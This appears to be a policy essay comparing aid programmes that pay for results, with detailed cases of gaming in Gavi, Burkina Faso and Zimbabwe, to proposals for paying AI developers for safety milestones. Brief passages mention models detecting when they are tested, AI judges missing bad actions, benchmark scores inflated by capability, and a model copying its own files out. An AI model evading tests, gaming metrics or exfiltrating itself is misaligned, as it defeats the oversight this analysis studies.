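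Many evaluations have no comparison group that received similar funding not tied to results. *Results-based financing in health* (McIsaac, Kutzin and colleagues, 2018) names the trials in Rwanda and Zambia as exceptions. In Cochrane's review, 49 studies compared paying for performance with business as usual, and only 17 compared it with another approach, usually similar funding without the condition.

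A programme can look very good even if nobody has tested whether paying for results helped. Nepal's Employment Fund paid training providers when their trainees were still in work after three and six months. The evaluation, one of the most favourable that Clist reviews, found that the programme raised employment outside farming by 15 to 16 percentage points. But the evaluators compared it with no programme, so the training might have helped just as much if the providers had received a flat fee.

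de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, in *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, a World Bank report from 2022, made the comparison with data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. In each country, some clinics received performance-based financing and others received money without conditions. Both groups could decide how to spend it, and both had supervision and had to account for the spending. Both generally did better than clinics that carried on as before. Performance-based financing did better than unconditional money only in raising the share of births in clinics. It brought no additional gain in prenatal visits, measles vaccination or contraceptive use, even though the unconditional schemes sometimes paid out much less.

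The increase in births in clinics is therefore the best-supported effect of the condition itself, although the two findings are not independent, because the pooled data include the Rwandan trial. The Rwandan trial also found an increase in tetanus vaccinations during pregnancy, but the pooled data from the five countries show no such advantage.

Donors have put more than $2.5 billion into performance-based financing for basic health care in poor countries, so the World Bank had good reason to hope for a better result. De Walque and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reformers may need to drop the performance pay and keep the rest of the package. They also point out that the link to results probably helped attract the donors' money. If so, the condition can benefit patients even if it hardly changes what clinics do, because clinics might have received less without it. Legislators might likewise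 agree to give safety researchers public compute only if the researchers had to show results.

This evidence applies differently to different AI proposals. A clinic that is short of drugs can buy them with its payments, but permission to sell a model gives a developer no resources for safety work. A licensing rule therefore relies on the condition alone, which is the part of these aid schemes with the weaker record. Frontier developers may have little need for extra resources, since they already have money, chips and skilled staff. De Walque and colleagues think performance pay may make sense in health systems that are already well funded and well run.

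University safety groups are more like the clinics. If a foundation rewards them with compute for reaching milestones and their research improves, the compute alone may explain the improvement. The foundation could test this by copying the Zambian trial. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* (Zeng, Shepard and colleagues, 2018) describes how 30 districts were divided into three groups, which received extra money tied to performance, extra money without conditions, or no extra money. Thirty research groups would be enough for a similar test, although a small effect would be hard to detect. There are too few frontier developers for such a test.

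### Effort, equipment and knowledge

Paying for results can make people try harder, but they may still fail for reasons other than effort. De Walque and colleagues studied prenatal consultations in five African countries and found that health workers carried out only about 50% to 60% of the steps that the World Health Organization considers essential. In up to a third of the cases where workers left out a step, they had the knowledge and equipment to do it. In the rest, they lacked something, such as a test kit or training, that a bonus for the worker could do little to provide.

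Trials have gone better when they paid for things within the worker's control. *Improving health worker performance through pay-for-performance programs*, a review by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, covers 21 such studies. The targeted results improved in 11 of 12 studies where payment depended at least partly on the worker's own performance, such as making a correct diagnosis, and in three of six where it depended on how many people used a service.

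In Sierra Leone, community health workers who earned about 23 cents per home visit on top of their wages made 7.4 visits per household in six months, compared with 5.3 for those on wages alone. The first group also earned more overall, but a slightly higher fixed wage is very unlikely to have produced 40% more visits. Tying pay to results probably does matter for individual workers.

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, however, health workers paid for results turned up more often, did more outreach and charged lower fees, but patient visits fell. J-PAL suggests that patients may have taken the extra outreach as a sign of poor care. The workers responded to the payment as intended, but they could not control what patients thought.

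AI developers also fall short on safety for different reasons. A company may skip a test it knows how to run because the test would delay a release, and a reward could change that. But nobody has a reliable method for showing that a very capable model will never act against its developer's wishes, and a reward for using such a method can't work until someone invents it.

Paying for outcomes might encourage people to look for new methods. J-PAL describes an experiment in India that paid some health workers for following clinical standards and others for reducing heavy bleeding after childbirth. On average, both kinds of payment had similar effects on patients. But among those paid for the outcome, the well-trained workers tended to try newer techniques and reduced the rate of bleeding by 11 percentage points, while the less skilled reduced it by less than one. Frontier developers employ some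 of the most skilled people in their field, so they might also do better if paid for outcomes rather than for following a list of procedures. But their outcomes would be harder to check, because a dangerous tendency in a model may stay hidden for months, while a doctor can see within hours whether a patient is bleeding.

### Where paying for results did better

Dijkstra sees the most value in paying for results when the recipient is a business, its aims differ from the payer's, few steps lie between the work and the result, and the result is easy to count. Her main examples are companies that connect poor households to water or electricity. Of 37 World Bank projects that paid for results in these services and in health care, 85% met or exceeded their objectives, compared with about 57% of 13 conventional projects in the same sectors. In Zambia, Sweden paid four companies for each off-grid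 electricity connection. By September 2019 they had made 145,000 connections, and the programme was on schedule.

These figures come mostly from projects judged against their own targets, which can be set too low. Dijkstra knows of no rigorous evaluation of the commercial schemes, partly because such companies do not usually receive aid, so there is no natural comparison group. Her four conditions are therefore a plausible interpretation of the record, but nobody has properly tested them.

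Frontier developers are businesses and would respond to a large enough reward, but how large it must be depends on the size of the recipient. In Britain's Girls' Education Challenge, charities took the payment terms seriously even though only about 10% of their money was at risk. Some national governments hardly reacted to agreements worth millions of pounds that depended entirely on results. A frontier developer would probably react just as little to a modest safety grant, but it could not ignore the loss of its market. Experience with small aid payments may therefore understate how strongly developers would respond to conditions on market access.

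Dijkstra argues that donors choose easy targets when they and the recipient depend on each other, as a donor country and a poor government often do. A donor can replace an electricity company, such as those in Zambia, fairly easily. But the US government has only a few frontier developers to choose from and wants them to stay ahead of China's, so it may be tempted to set targets that they are sure to meet.

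Developers also meet the condition about different aims, but only for part of their work. A company already wants its models to follow instructions and not to embarrass it in front of customers. Paying for that would repeat Britain's mistake in Rwanda, where the government already wanted more children in school. A company has much less reason to delay a profitable release, share a useful safety method with its rivals or spend scarce chips on studying a danger that may never appear, so a reward could change its behaviour in these cases. It would also be most tempted in these cases to meet the milestone only on paper.

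The condition about few steps is harder for safety research to meet. Once an electricity company connects a house, the family has light that evening. A safety research team first has to find a promising method and show that it works on an AI company's newest model. The company then has to adopt the method, which may make the model slower or perform worse, and the method has to keep working when millions of customers use the model in ways the team did not foresee. Paying for the research rewards only the first of these steps, while a payment for the final result comes late and depends on many things besides the research. Payment by results is better suited to more direct safety measures, such as protecting a trained model's files from theft.

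Safety is also hard to measure. An inspector can visit a house and see whether the light works, but the most important result in AI safety is that a catastrophe does not happen, and a lucky company can have the same record as a safe one. Suppose one company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the ceiling the AI Futures Project uses as an illustration, and another runs a tenth of that risk. After a year, the riskier company has an 89% chance of a clean record and the safer one a 99% chance, so a government that paid for clean records would usually pay both. To distinguish them, it would have to pay for something it can observe before any disaster, such as a test or audit result. That works only if companies that do well on the test or audit are in fact safer.

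## Which AI safety milestones are sound enough to pay for?

Aid agencies place what they might pay for on a results chain, which runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impacts. Holzapfel and Janus (2015), in *Improving education outcomes by linking payments to results*, illustrate it with schools. The education budget is an input, a workshop for teachers is an activity, the number of teachers trained is an output, and what pupils learn is an outcome. Impacts are long-term effects, such as lower youth unemployment. For an AI developer, chips reserved for safety work are an input, running a safety test is an activity, and a working system for monitoring its models is an output. An outcome would be models that do less harm in use, and the hoped-for impact is that no catastrophe happens.

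### Control and easy targets

A recipient has the most control over the early steps in the chain, and a payer that wants to spend its budget on schedule also prefers to pay for those steps. For example, paying for a teacher workshop is less risky for both sides than paying for better exam results.

Holzapfel and Janus compared five education schemes. The two largest were loans of $122 million from the World Bank to Tanzania and $200 million from the Asian Development Bank to Sri Lanka. Only 13% of the money in Tanzania and 20% in Sri Lanka depended on outcomes. In the other three, which were modelled on Cash on Delivery aid, 98% to 100% of the money depended on outcomes, but they were worth only about $62 million together. One of the Sri Lankan scheme's aims was a more capable education ministry. Capability is hard to measure, so one indicator was that a monitoring and support unit existed,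 with a head and key staff.

Holzapfel and Janus recommend paying for outcomes as far as possible. The record only weakly supports this advice. Two of the three outcome-based schemes, Britain's projects in Rwanda and Ethiopia, had little effect, so avoiding easy targets does not guarantee results. The ministries received no money in advance and had limited influence over who sat or passed an exam.

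Holzapfel and Janus also cite a more cautious rule from O'Brien and Kanbur, that funders should pay for an early step only when both sides are confident it leads to the goal. This rule is hard to meet in AI safety, where researchers often disagree about which steps lead to which results.

Easy targets can also look more durable than they are. In *Why the "Results Agenda" Produces Few Results*, Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) sorted 826 targets from 250 World Bank projects by what each target measured. The projects had all spent money on environmental institutions and ended between 2003 and 2009. Form targets record that something exists, such as an office of Ghana's environmental agency in each of the country's ten regions. A middle group records activity, such as whether Argentina regularly updates its forest inventory. Function targets record whether an institution achieves its purpose,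 such as how much water Senegal's water company loses.

During the projects, governments achieved 76% of the form targets and 70% of the function targets, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the researchers checked again in early 2013, 97% of the form targets still held, compared with only 59% of the function targets. They found new data for only 347 of the 826 targets, and a government may stop publishing a figure once it gets worse, so the true rates may be lower. The 97% is also weak evidence of lasting benefit, because an office can stay open for years without doing anything useful.

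Buntaine and colleagues think governments choose between the two kinds of target by comparing the expected rewards. Suppose a form target pays $10 million and a government has a 95% chance of meeting it, for an expected reward of $9.5 million. If a function target pays $15 million and the government has a 60% chance of meeting it, the expected reward is only $9 million, so the government does better with the form target. A more capable government with a 70% chance would expect $10.5 million and choose function. Bank staff have little reason to object to the easier target, since successful projects help their careers. According to Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, countries that depended on cheap loans were more likely to pick cosmetic (form) targets, as the theory predicts, even after the researchers adjusted for income.

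AI developers that could choose their own milestones would probably sort themselves in the same way. A company with good safety practices could accept a difficult test, while one with poor practices would offer to publish a policy. The payer would then learn least about the riskiest companies.

A school programme in Ethiopia shows what can go wrong when the payer lacks good measurements at the start. In 2018, the World Bank and other donors began paying for results under the government's education reform. Yorke, Asegdom and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Programme for Results approach fit for purpose?*, interviewed 72 donors and officials who had designed or run the programme. They found that it had helped to move attention from inputs to results, but doubted whether these were the right results. Only 40% of the targets concerned learning, the reform's main aim, according to *Poorly conceived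 payment-on-results funding threatens to undermine education aid* (2022), the University of Cambridge's summary of the study. The programme measured attainment in 2,000 schools the government had already identified as needing improvement, so the standard required was often low, and one donor called the targets "a bit soft".

The donors had also set targets before anyone had a reliable way to measure them, and one of the targets was better data collection. The schools could then appear to have got worse simply because accurate figures had replaced flattering ones. An AI developer that installs a better system for monitoring its models could have the same problem, because it will catch more bad behaviour and earn less under a contract that pays for fewer recorded incidents.

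### Eight milestones compared

A payer needs to ask whether the recipient controls a milestone, whether an outsider can check it, and whether it tracks the outcome that matters. The e-Pact consortium's *What makes a good indicator for a Payment by Results programme?* (2020) gives similar advice, based on its work checking results for a British water and sanitation programme. A donor that pays for handwashing stations, for instance, may get cheap stations that don't change anyone's habits. With AI, the payer also needs to ask how long a result will stay valid, which matters less in aid. A finding that a pump fills a can within two minutes means much the same thing a year later, but developers replace their models every few months, and a result for one model may be weak evidence about the next.

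| Milestone | Does the developer control it? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it track real danger? | Does it stay valid for the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Yes, the company writes it | Yes, by reading it | Barely: staff may not follow it | The document lasts, but its limits may be out of date |
| Completed tests | Yes | Yes, with access to the records | Weakly: a model can do badly and the test still counts | No, the company must repeat them |
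| Score on an alignment benchmark | Largely, through training | Yes, if the outsider runs the test | Unclear: a high score may only reflect general ability | Often not, because models soon reach the top |
| Low rate of bad behaviour in simulated work | Partly: training may not remove every bad habit | Partly: judges can disagree about what is bad | Fairly well, if the simulation resembles real use | Only with new simulations |
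| Accepted safety case | Partly: the reviewer decides | The evidence yes, the overall judgement less so | Possibly well, if its main assumptions are true | No, the company must argue it again |
| Assessor's risk estimate | Partly: the assessor may be wrong or hard to persuade | The reasoning yes, the number no | It aims directly at danger but may be far off | The question does, the answer doesn't |
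| Safety research produced | The amount yes, discoveries no | The amount yes, the value with difficulty | Indirectly, if someone uses the findings | Some findings carry over |
| Model files protected against theft | Largely | Yes, by trying to copy them | Yes, for theft | Mostly, with repeat checks |

### Policies and completed tests

A published safety policy is a target of form, much like Ghana's regional offices. It can help outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised, but a payer shouldn't spend much on it because any developer can write one in a few weeks.

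Completing a test is an activity, so the company gets the same reward whether its model does well or badly. This gives it less reason to rig the result, though it can look like a flaw. The British water programme sometimes took a similar approach. The donor wanted latrines and taps that people would still use years later, but it could not measure that before the contracts ended, so in some cases it paid suppliers to report on how likely continued use was, whatever they found. e-Pact says even modest payments made people think harder about what they were measuring, but some other indicators required so much paperwork that people nicknamed the programme "payment by paperwork".

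A funder could reasonably pay a developer a small fixed sum to run an agreed test and publish the result. The funder would be buying information and should not count the payment as evidence that the model is safe.

### Benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks aim to measure safety, for example whether a model tells the truth or refuses to help with a crime. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it across many models. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, a well-known test of truthful answers. A company could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model, which it was going to do anyway, and that model may be more dangerous.

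A payer could try to reward only the amount by which a model exceeds the usual safety score for its capability. If models of a given capability usually score 80 on a safety benchmark and a company's model scores 86, the payer would reward six points. But this requires a reliable estimate of the usual score, and at any time there are few models near the frontier on which to base one.

Scores can also change very fast. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, tests general ability rather than safety, but it shows how fast. At its launch every frontier model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Within months OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. A contract that rewarded a score of 50% would have looked very ambitious at signing and been trivial to meet by the end of the year. The 99.9% score also depended on OpenAI's own adapter, software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. A contract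 would therefore have to specify the software around the model as well as the model.

It would also have to specify who reports the score. On the day OpenAI announced Astra, its web page first listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% less than three hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. That may well be true, but if a payment had depended on a rate below 3%, the change would have determined whether OpenAI received it.

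Some of these problems have known remedies. A Tanzanian charity, Twaweza, paid teachers about $2.80 for each test that a child in their class passed. To protect the tests, according to Holzapfel and Janus, it wrote ten versions for each subject and year group, gave each child one at random, and sent its own testers to examine children one at a time without the teacher. Afterwards it searched the results for signs of cheating and found manipulation in two schools. An outside body could likewise keep a large stock of secret questions and run AI safety tests itself. It would need to keep the difficulty constant, which is hard. Ethiopia's exam for 16-year-olds varied so much in difficulty that verifiers had to review the pass mark.

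Keeping a test secret doesn't solve the problem that Ren and colleagues found. Holzapfel and Janus would accept a stand-in for the real goal only if the work of improving it overlaps with the work of achieving the goal. A child who passes a fair reading test can read, but a model may pass a fair alignment test simply because it is good at tests. A benchmark score alone is therefore not a sound basis for a large payment.

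### Bad behaviour in simulated work

In a more realistic test, a developer gives its model simulated office tasks and counts how often it lies, breaks a rule or damages something. This comes closer to measuring an outcome, and it is cheap to repeat, which allows a more precise estimate. If a model completes 3,000 varied tasks without misbehaving, the tester can be about 95% confident that the model's true rate of misbehavior on such tasks is below one in 1,000.

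One bad action in 1,000 tasks may still be too many for a model that handles a million tasks a day, since that rate allows up to 1,000 bad actions daily. Another AI model usually judges which actions were bad, because people can't read so many transcripts. Suppose this judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks, and the model being tested misbehaved in three of 3,000. The judge will flag about 30 harmless tasks along with the three bad ones. People could review those 33, but they probably wouldn't see any bad action the judge had missed.

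*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) measured agreement among three AI judges labelling 200 items in each of several scenarios. Kappa, the usual measure, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.84 in one scenario and 0.44 in another. In a spot check of the scenario with less agreement, only 1% of the labels were "unsafe" and the judges differed on six items. When bad behaviour is that rare, even six disputed items can decide whether a company gets paid.

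The paper also separates judges that see only a user's request from those that also see the model's reply. Its main warning is that recognising a harmful request does not show that a system will behave safely. A developer could install a very accurate filter for dangerous questions and still have a model that responds badly.

Simulations are worth using as a basis for small, regular payments if an outsider designs new ones for each model. They are less suitable for large payments, partly because some models can detect when they are being tested.

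### Safety cases and risk estimates

A safety case can bring together everything known about one system, including test results, security and emergency plans. It is harder to game with a single trick than a benchmark is. But a safety case is an argument, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether to accept it. e-Pact's first requirement is that an indicator determine the payment unambiguously. A safety case meets this requirement only if the contract names one reviewer and makes that reviewer's decision final.

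This makes safety cases better suited to granting permission than to paying per unit of progress. A regulator can reject a case, explain why and ask for another, but it would struggle to say that one accepted case was 20% better than another and deserved 20% more money.

Risk estimates provide a number, and of all these milestones they come closest to what the payer cares about, but they are hard to check. If an assessor puts the chance of catastrophe over the next month at 1% and the month passes without one, the estimate could still have been ten times too high or too low. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather, but assessors of catastrophe have no such record. Averaging several assessors' estimates reduces their individual errors, but not an error they all share.

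Baselines are also a problem. One supplier in the British water programme asked local partners to score their own capacity, and many gave themselves high marks at the start, which left little improvement to measure. A developer paid for reducing its estimated risk would have an incentive to do the opposite and make its current systems look as dangerous as it could without losing permission to run them.

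### Safety research

A payer can easily count safety papers, but it wants good ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people and AI models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

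Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, when the team kept only judgements that researchers were strongly confident about. The team also limited the final benchmark to pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. It estimates human agreement on these at 77%. The best AI model, Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance.

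The 77% overstates how well the experts would judge real applications. After discussion, the researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons Baig and colleagues made between proposals on the same question. Researchers building a benchmark can leave out the other 288, but a foundation has to accept or reject every application.

People could plausibly do better. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Finished research should also be easier to judge than a proposal, because the reviewer can see whether the method worked. Since the same model wrote all the proposals, they may also have been unusually similar in quality.

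AI judges look better in some other work. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas in 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with one another (0.57). But Astra fell short on soundness, which is probably what a payer most needs to know and was also where the experts agreed least.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a reviewer who read a summary of a real 2026 paper by Libon and colleagues about testing whether an untrusted AI agent's work is safe to use. The reviewer gave it zero for soundness, guessed that an AI had written it, and rated it below two proposals that AI models had written. The reviewer may have been right about the soundness, but a team whose payment depended on that one opinion would have received nothing.

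Paying for citations would avoid the need for reviewers. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper collects citations as a rough measure of its value, and notes that this favours improvements in algorithms and efficiency that many other researchers can use. A safety funder that paid for citations might therefore reward work that makes AI more capable.

A funder would do better to pay for research that solves a problem defined in advance, such as finding a planted flaw. It would still need ordinary grants for research whose value nobody can specify beforehand.

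### Why nobody can pay for the absence of catastrophe

A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a company is safe, because a risky company will usually have such a year too. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. To be 95% confident that a company's risk of catastrophe is below 0.1% a month, a payer would need about 3,000 months without one. Collecting that many would take 83 years even if the payer pooled the records of three frontier companies, and by then the earliest records would be about models that nobody had used for decades.

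The incentive would also be weak. A company that loses a bonus after a catastrophe may already have lost everything else, and a bad enough disaster may leave no payer to withhold the money. According to Holzapfel and Janus, aid agencies hardly ever pay for long-term impacts, because these usually appear after a programme has ended and have too many other causes.

### Narrow results that may qualify

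A payer can still buy specific protections that engineers understand well, rather than "safety" as a whole. Protection against theft of a model's files is a good example, because a thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. To steal the files, a thief has to get them out of the building, and the company can block the routes.

Suppose a model's files take up two terabytes, and the company limits the data leaving a research cluster to ten gigabytes a day. Copying the files out over the network would then take 200 days, which gives the company time to notice. An inspector can test the limit in an afternoon by trying to send more. The same limit would slow down a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, and if the next model is larger it will take even longer to steal. (The numbers are invented, and a thief could compress the files or carry them out on a disk, so the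 milestone would have to cover those routes too.)

This meets O'Brien and Kanbur's condition for paying for an early step, because both sides understand how the limit protects the files. It is also a target of function, whereas a target of form would only require the company to have a security department. If hired intruders try for eight weeks to copy the files and fail, the company has shown that the department can do its job, at least against those intruders. The payer should still set the standard above what the company would do anyway, since developers already want to keep their models from rivals.

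Emergency shutdown could qualify for similar reasons. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. A payer could go further and reward a company for stopping every copy of a model within, say, ten minutes of an unannounced order. An observer with a stopwatch could verify this, and the company could repeat the drill for each new model. But a drill can't show whether managers would stop a profitable model in a real emergency if they weren't sure anything was wrong.

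## How do recipients game an indicator, and by how much?

In the best-documented case of inflated results in aid, the vaccine alliance Gavi paid governments $290 million for vaccinating more children, although household surveys suggested they had earned about $150 million. Poor record-keeping explains part of the difference, and the surveys also had errors, so nobody knows exactly how much of it was gaming.

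### Four kinds of gaming

The simplest way to game an indicator is to report false data. In 2014 Burkina Faso expanded a performance-based financing scheme for clinics, with support from the World Bank. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde, 2020) covers six of these clinics, where one of the researchers lived while observing the staff. Staff in all six falsified medical registers, often openly. At one clinic, three staff members counted the clinic's consultations two days before an audit and found that they had seen too few one-year-olds. The head nurse then wrote in a consultation that never happened. Auditors checked each clinic's total by recounting the entries in the same registers, so they mostly caught arithmetic mistakes.

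A recipient can also choose easy cases. The scheme in Burkina Faso paid for home visits to families, which were supposed to take an hour each. One midwife filled in the forms with women who were already in the maternity ward. That was partly a false report too, since nobody had visited a home. In a clearer example from outside aid, *Quality and Performance Measurement in Primary Diabetes Care* describes how family doctors in Shanghai enrolled healthy people, who are easier to look after than real diabetics, as diabetics under an indicator that the city dropped in 2016.

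Recipients can game an indicator without lying about results by bargaining for a low target or baseline before the programme starts. The World Bank's tendency to choose targets that governments were sure to meet shows how willing a payer can be to accept such targets. In the invented pump programme, a result of 74% earned $9.6 million. If the ministry had persuaded the donor to set the baseline at 44% instead of 50%, the same result would have earned the full $12 million.

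Finally, a recipient can work to raise its score without improving what the indicator is meant to measure. In Burkina Faso, drug managers at two clinics kept boxes of medicine on the floor and moved them onto the shelves just before the auditors arrived. Staff wore lab coats with name badges on audit days, though they usually found the coats too hot to work in. Some clinics put up curtains to earn points for privacy, but most still examined several patients at once.

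Strict rules made gaming worse. One midwife told Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues about submitting 30 charts of women in labour and scoring zero on all of them because they recorded blood pressure every two hours instead of every four, as the rule required. "Since that day, I always get a score of 100%," the midwife said. The researchers repeatedly saw this midwife falsify the charts. At the programme's annual meeting, the growing use of these charts was presented in a graph as a success.

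Six clinics are too few to represent a country, and the researchers did not estimate what share of the entries was false. Estimating that share requires comparing reports with an independent count.

### Gavi's $20 per child

In 2000 Gavi offered poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported had received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The count came from the governments' own health records. Gavi says its board chose these records because it needed up-to-date figures and wanted to strengthen government data systems instead of building parallel ones.

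*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the official figures with household surveys. In the 51 countries that received these payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006, but the surveys showed only 7.4 million. Gavi had therefore paid about $39 for each additional child counted in the surveys, nearly twice the agreed price. The survey estimate is rough, with a range of 5.7 to 9.2 million children, for whom Gavi would have paid between $115 million and $184 million at the agreed price.

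Six governments reported about four times as many additional vaccinated children as the surveys showed, and ten more reported over twice as many. Another 23 overstated the increase by less than that, and eight understated it. A government that vaccinated 100,000 more children earned $2 million if it reported the true number and $8 million if it reported four times as many.

Lim said in the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) that the causes of the gaps were uncertain but might include poor records in health centres and pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. He did not accuse anyone of fraud, but the gaps began to widen at about the time Gavi started funding the countries.

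Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also found that the payments led governments to exaggerate. They estimated that the scheme caused 41 African countries to overstate vaccination coverage by 5%, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

This finding is compatible with paying double because Gavi paid for increases in coverage, and a small error in a level can be a large error in a change. Suppose a country's true coverage rises from 60% to 66%, but the government overstates the second figure by 5% and reports 69.3%. The reported increase is then 9.3 points instead of six, and the country earns 55% too much. Most schemes that pay per unit of progress have this weakness.

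Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in schools, where national governments were often the ones misled. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant per pupil, the gap between official and survey enrolment figures, which had averaged 2.4 percentage points, grew by about another ten points. A finance ministry can therefore pass on a false figure in good faith if the schools or clinics below it gain from exaggerating.

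### Were the surveys right?

Gavi replied that no single way of counting vaccinations is a gold standard. It argued that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering how many doses each child has had. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, stood by their higher estimates. Gavi still suspended the payments while a group of experts reviewed the data. According to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*, it agreed in March 2009 to resume them for all but seven countries and noted that nobody had found any misuse of the money. The experts advised Gavi to base future rewards partly on the share of children vaccinated, since the number vaccinated can rise just because there are more births.

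Ruth Levine, in a comment for the Center for Global Development, argued that the true figure usually lies between the official and survey figures. If it lay exactly halfway, Gavi overpaid by about $77 million, roughly a quarter of what it spent. *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), another Center for Global Development commentary, criticized Lim and colleagues for filling gaps in the data with complex and poorly explained statistics. It also pointed to the eight countries that had claimed too little. Officials seeking more money would not do that, so some of the gap between official and survey figures was probably error.

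The extent of gaming can be hard to measure because surveys can disagree. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 years of coverage figures for the third vaccine dose. Estimates from a general health survey and a larger survey devoted to vaccination were very different, though the surveys were only a year apart.

| Year | General health survey | Vaccination survey | Government figure |
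|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 32% | – | 66% |
| 2005 | – | 66% | 69% |
| 2010 | 36% | – | 86% |
| 2011 | – | 60% | 87% |
| 2015 | 53% | – | 96% |

Mothers' faulty recall explains some of the low figures. For 595 children in the 2012 vaccination survey, researchers had both an account from the mother or carer and the register of a nearby clinic. The registers recorded a third dose for 77.6% of these children, while carers reported one for 47.4%. That supports Gavi's reply, although staff in Burkina Faso falsified the same kind of register.

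But even the vaccination surveys, which Ethiopian officials trust more, show no rise in coverage between 2005 and 2011, while the government's figure rose by 18 points. In the six years without a new survey, Gavi paid Ethiopia $13.96 million in rewards for reported increases. The two vaccination surveys chose households differently, so coverage may have risen slightly, but an 18-point increase is hard to believe.

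*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017), by two researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a stronger challenge to the idea that money caused the exaggeration. It used 71 surveys to compare DTP3, the rewarded dose, with four other vaccinations. If the reward had caused the exaggeration, the gap between official and survey figures should have been larger for DTP3 than for the others. But the typical gap was 27 percentage points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 for the others. The data cover 2009 to 2013, after the period that Lim and colleagues studied, so DTP3 may have had a larger gap earlier. The reward may also have inflated the figures for the other vaccinations, because a clerk who invents one dose may also invent the others that a child should have had. Still, it seems likely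 that many countries would have overstated their coverage without any payment.

Official figures have not become more accurate since then. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* reports that WHO and UNICEF adjusted low-income countries' figures by less than one point on average in 1999, but were cutting them by six points by 2017. The Center does not know why the adjustments grew, and WHO and UNICEF may simply have become stricter.

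*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) found that eligibility for Gavi's support still raised coverage with the same vaccine. It compared 51 countries that were eligible throughout with 37 that never were. Eligibility raised coverage by about 12 percentage points in WHO and UNICEF data, and by about eight in household surveys, where governments have no chance to inflate the figure. The survey estimate is about a third smaller, but the margins of error are wide enough for that difference to be chance.

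An earlier paper, *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), found no increase in vaccination rates for cheap existing vaccines in countries near Gavi's income limit. Jaupart and colleagues attribute this to a method too weak to detect the effect. Their own result looks more convincing for poor countries, but it measures the effect of everything Gavi did, including supplying vaccines, so it cannot show how much the $20 reward contributed.

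### Circumcisions in Zimbabwe

A circumcision programme in Zimbabwe gives a closer view of false reporting because its verifiers tried to find the patients. Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by up to 60%, and from 2015 the Gates Foundation paid the charity Population Services International to expand the programme. The charity and its staff were paid for each circumcision. The charity and the local recruiters who signed up patients earned more when the patient was between 15 and 29.

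Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, analysed 2,565 records that the programme had selected for interviews. Verifiers could not interview 45% of the patients. Of the 1,412 they did interview, 19% gave answers that did not plausibly match the record, such as saying they had never had the operation, and the researchers classed these records as over-reported. The over-reported share of the sampled records was therefore between about 10%, if every missing patient was genuine, and about 55%, if none were.

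Over-reporting was more common where the payment was higher. For patients aged 15 to 29, the odds of over-reporting were 2.21 times those for boys under 15, after the researchers adjusted for other differences such as the type of clinic. If 12% of the younger boys' records were over-reported, for example, that ratio would mean about 23% in the better-paid group. (The abstract gives 2.92, but in the detailed results that figure is the odds ratio for patients whom the verifiers did not interview.)

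Another possible reason, besides the payment, is that young men are more embarrassed than boys, or keener to avoid a follow-up visit, and so give false answers. Nearly half of the 34 verifiers interviewed for *A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) had met patients who admitted giving false or misleading contact details. Some schoolboys had signed their own consent forms under invented names so that their parents would not find out.

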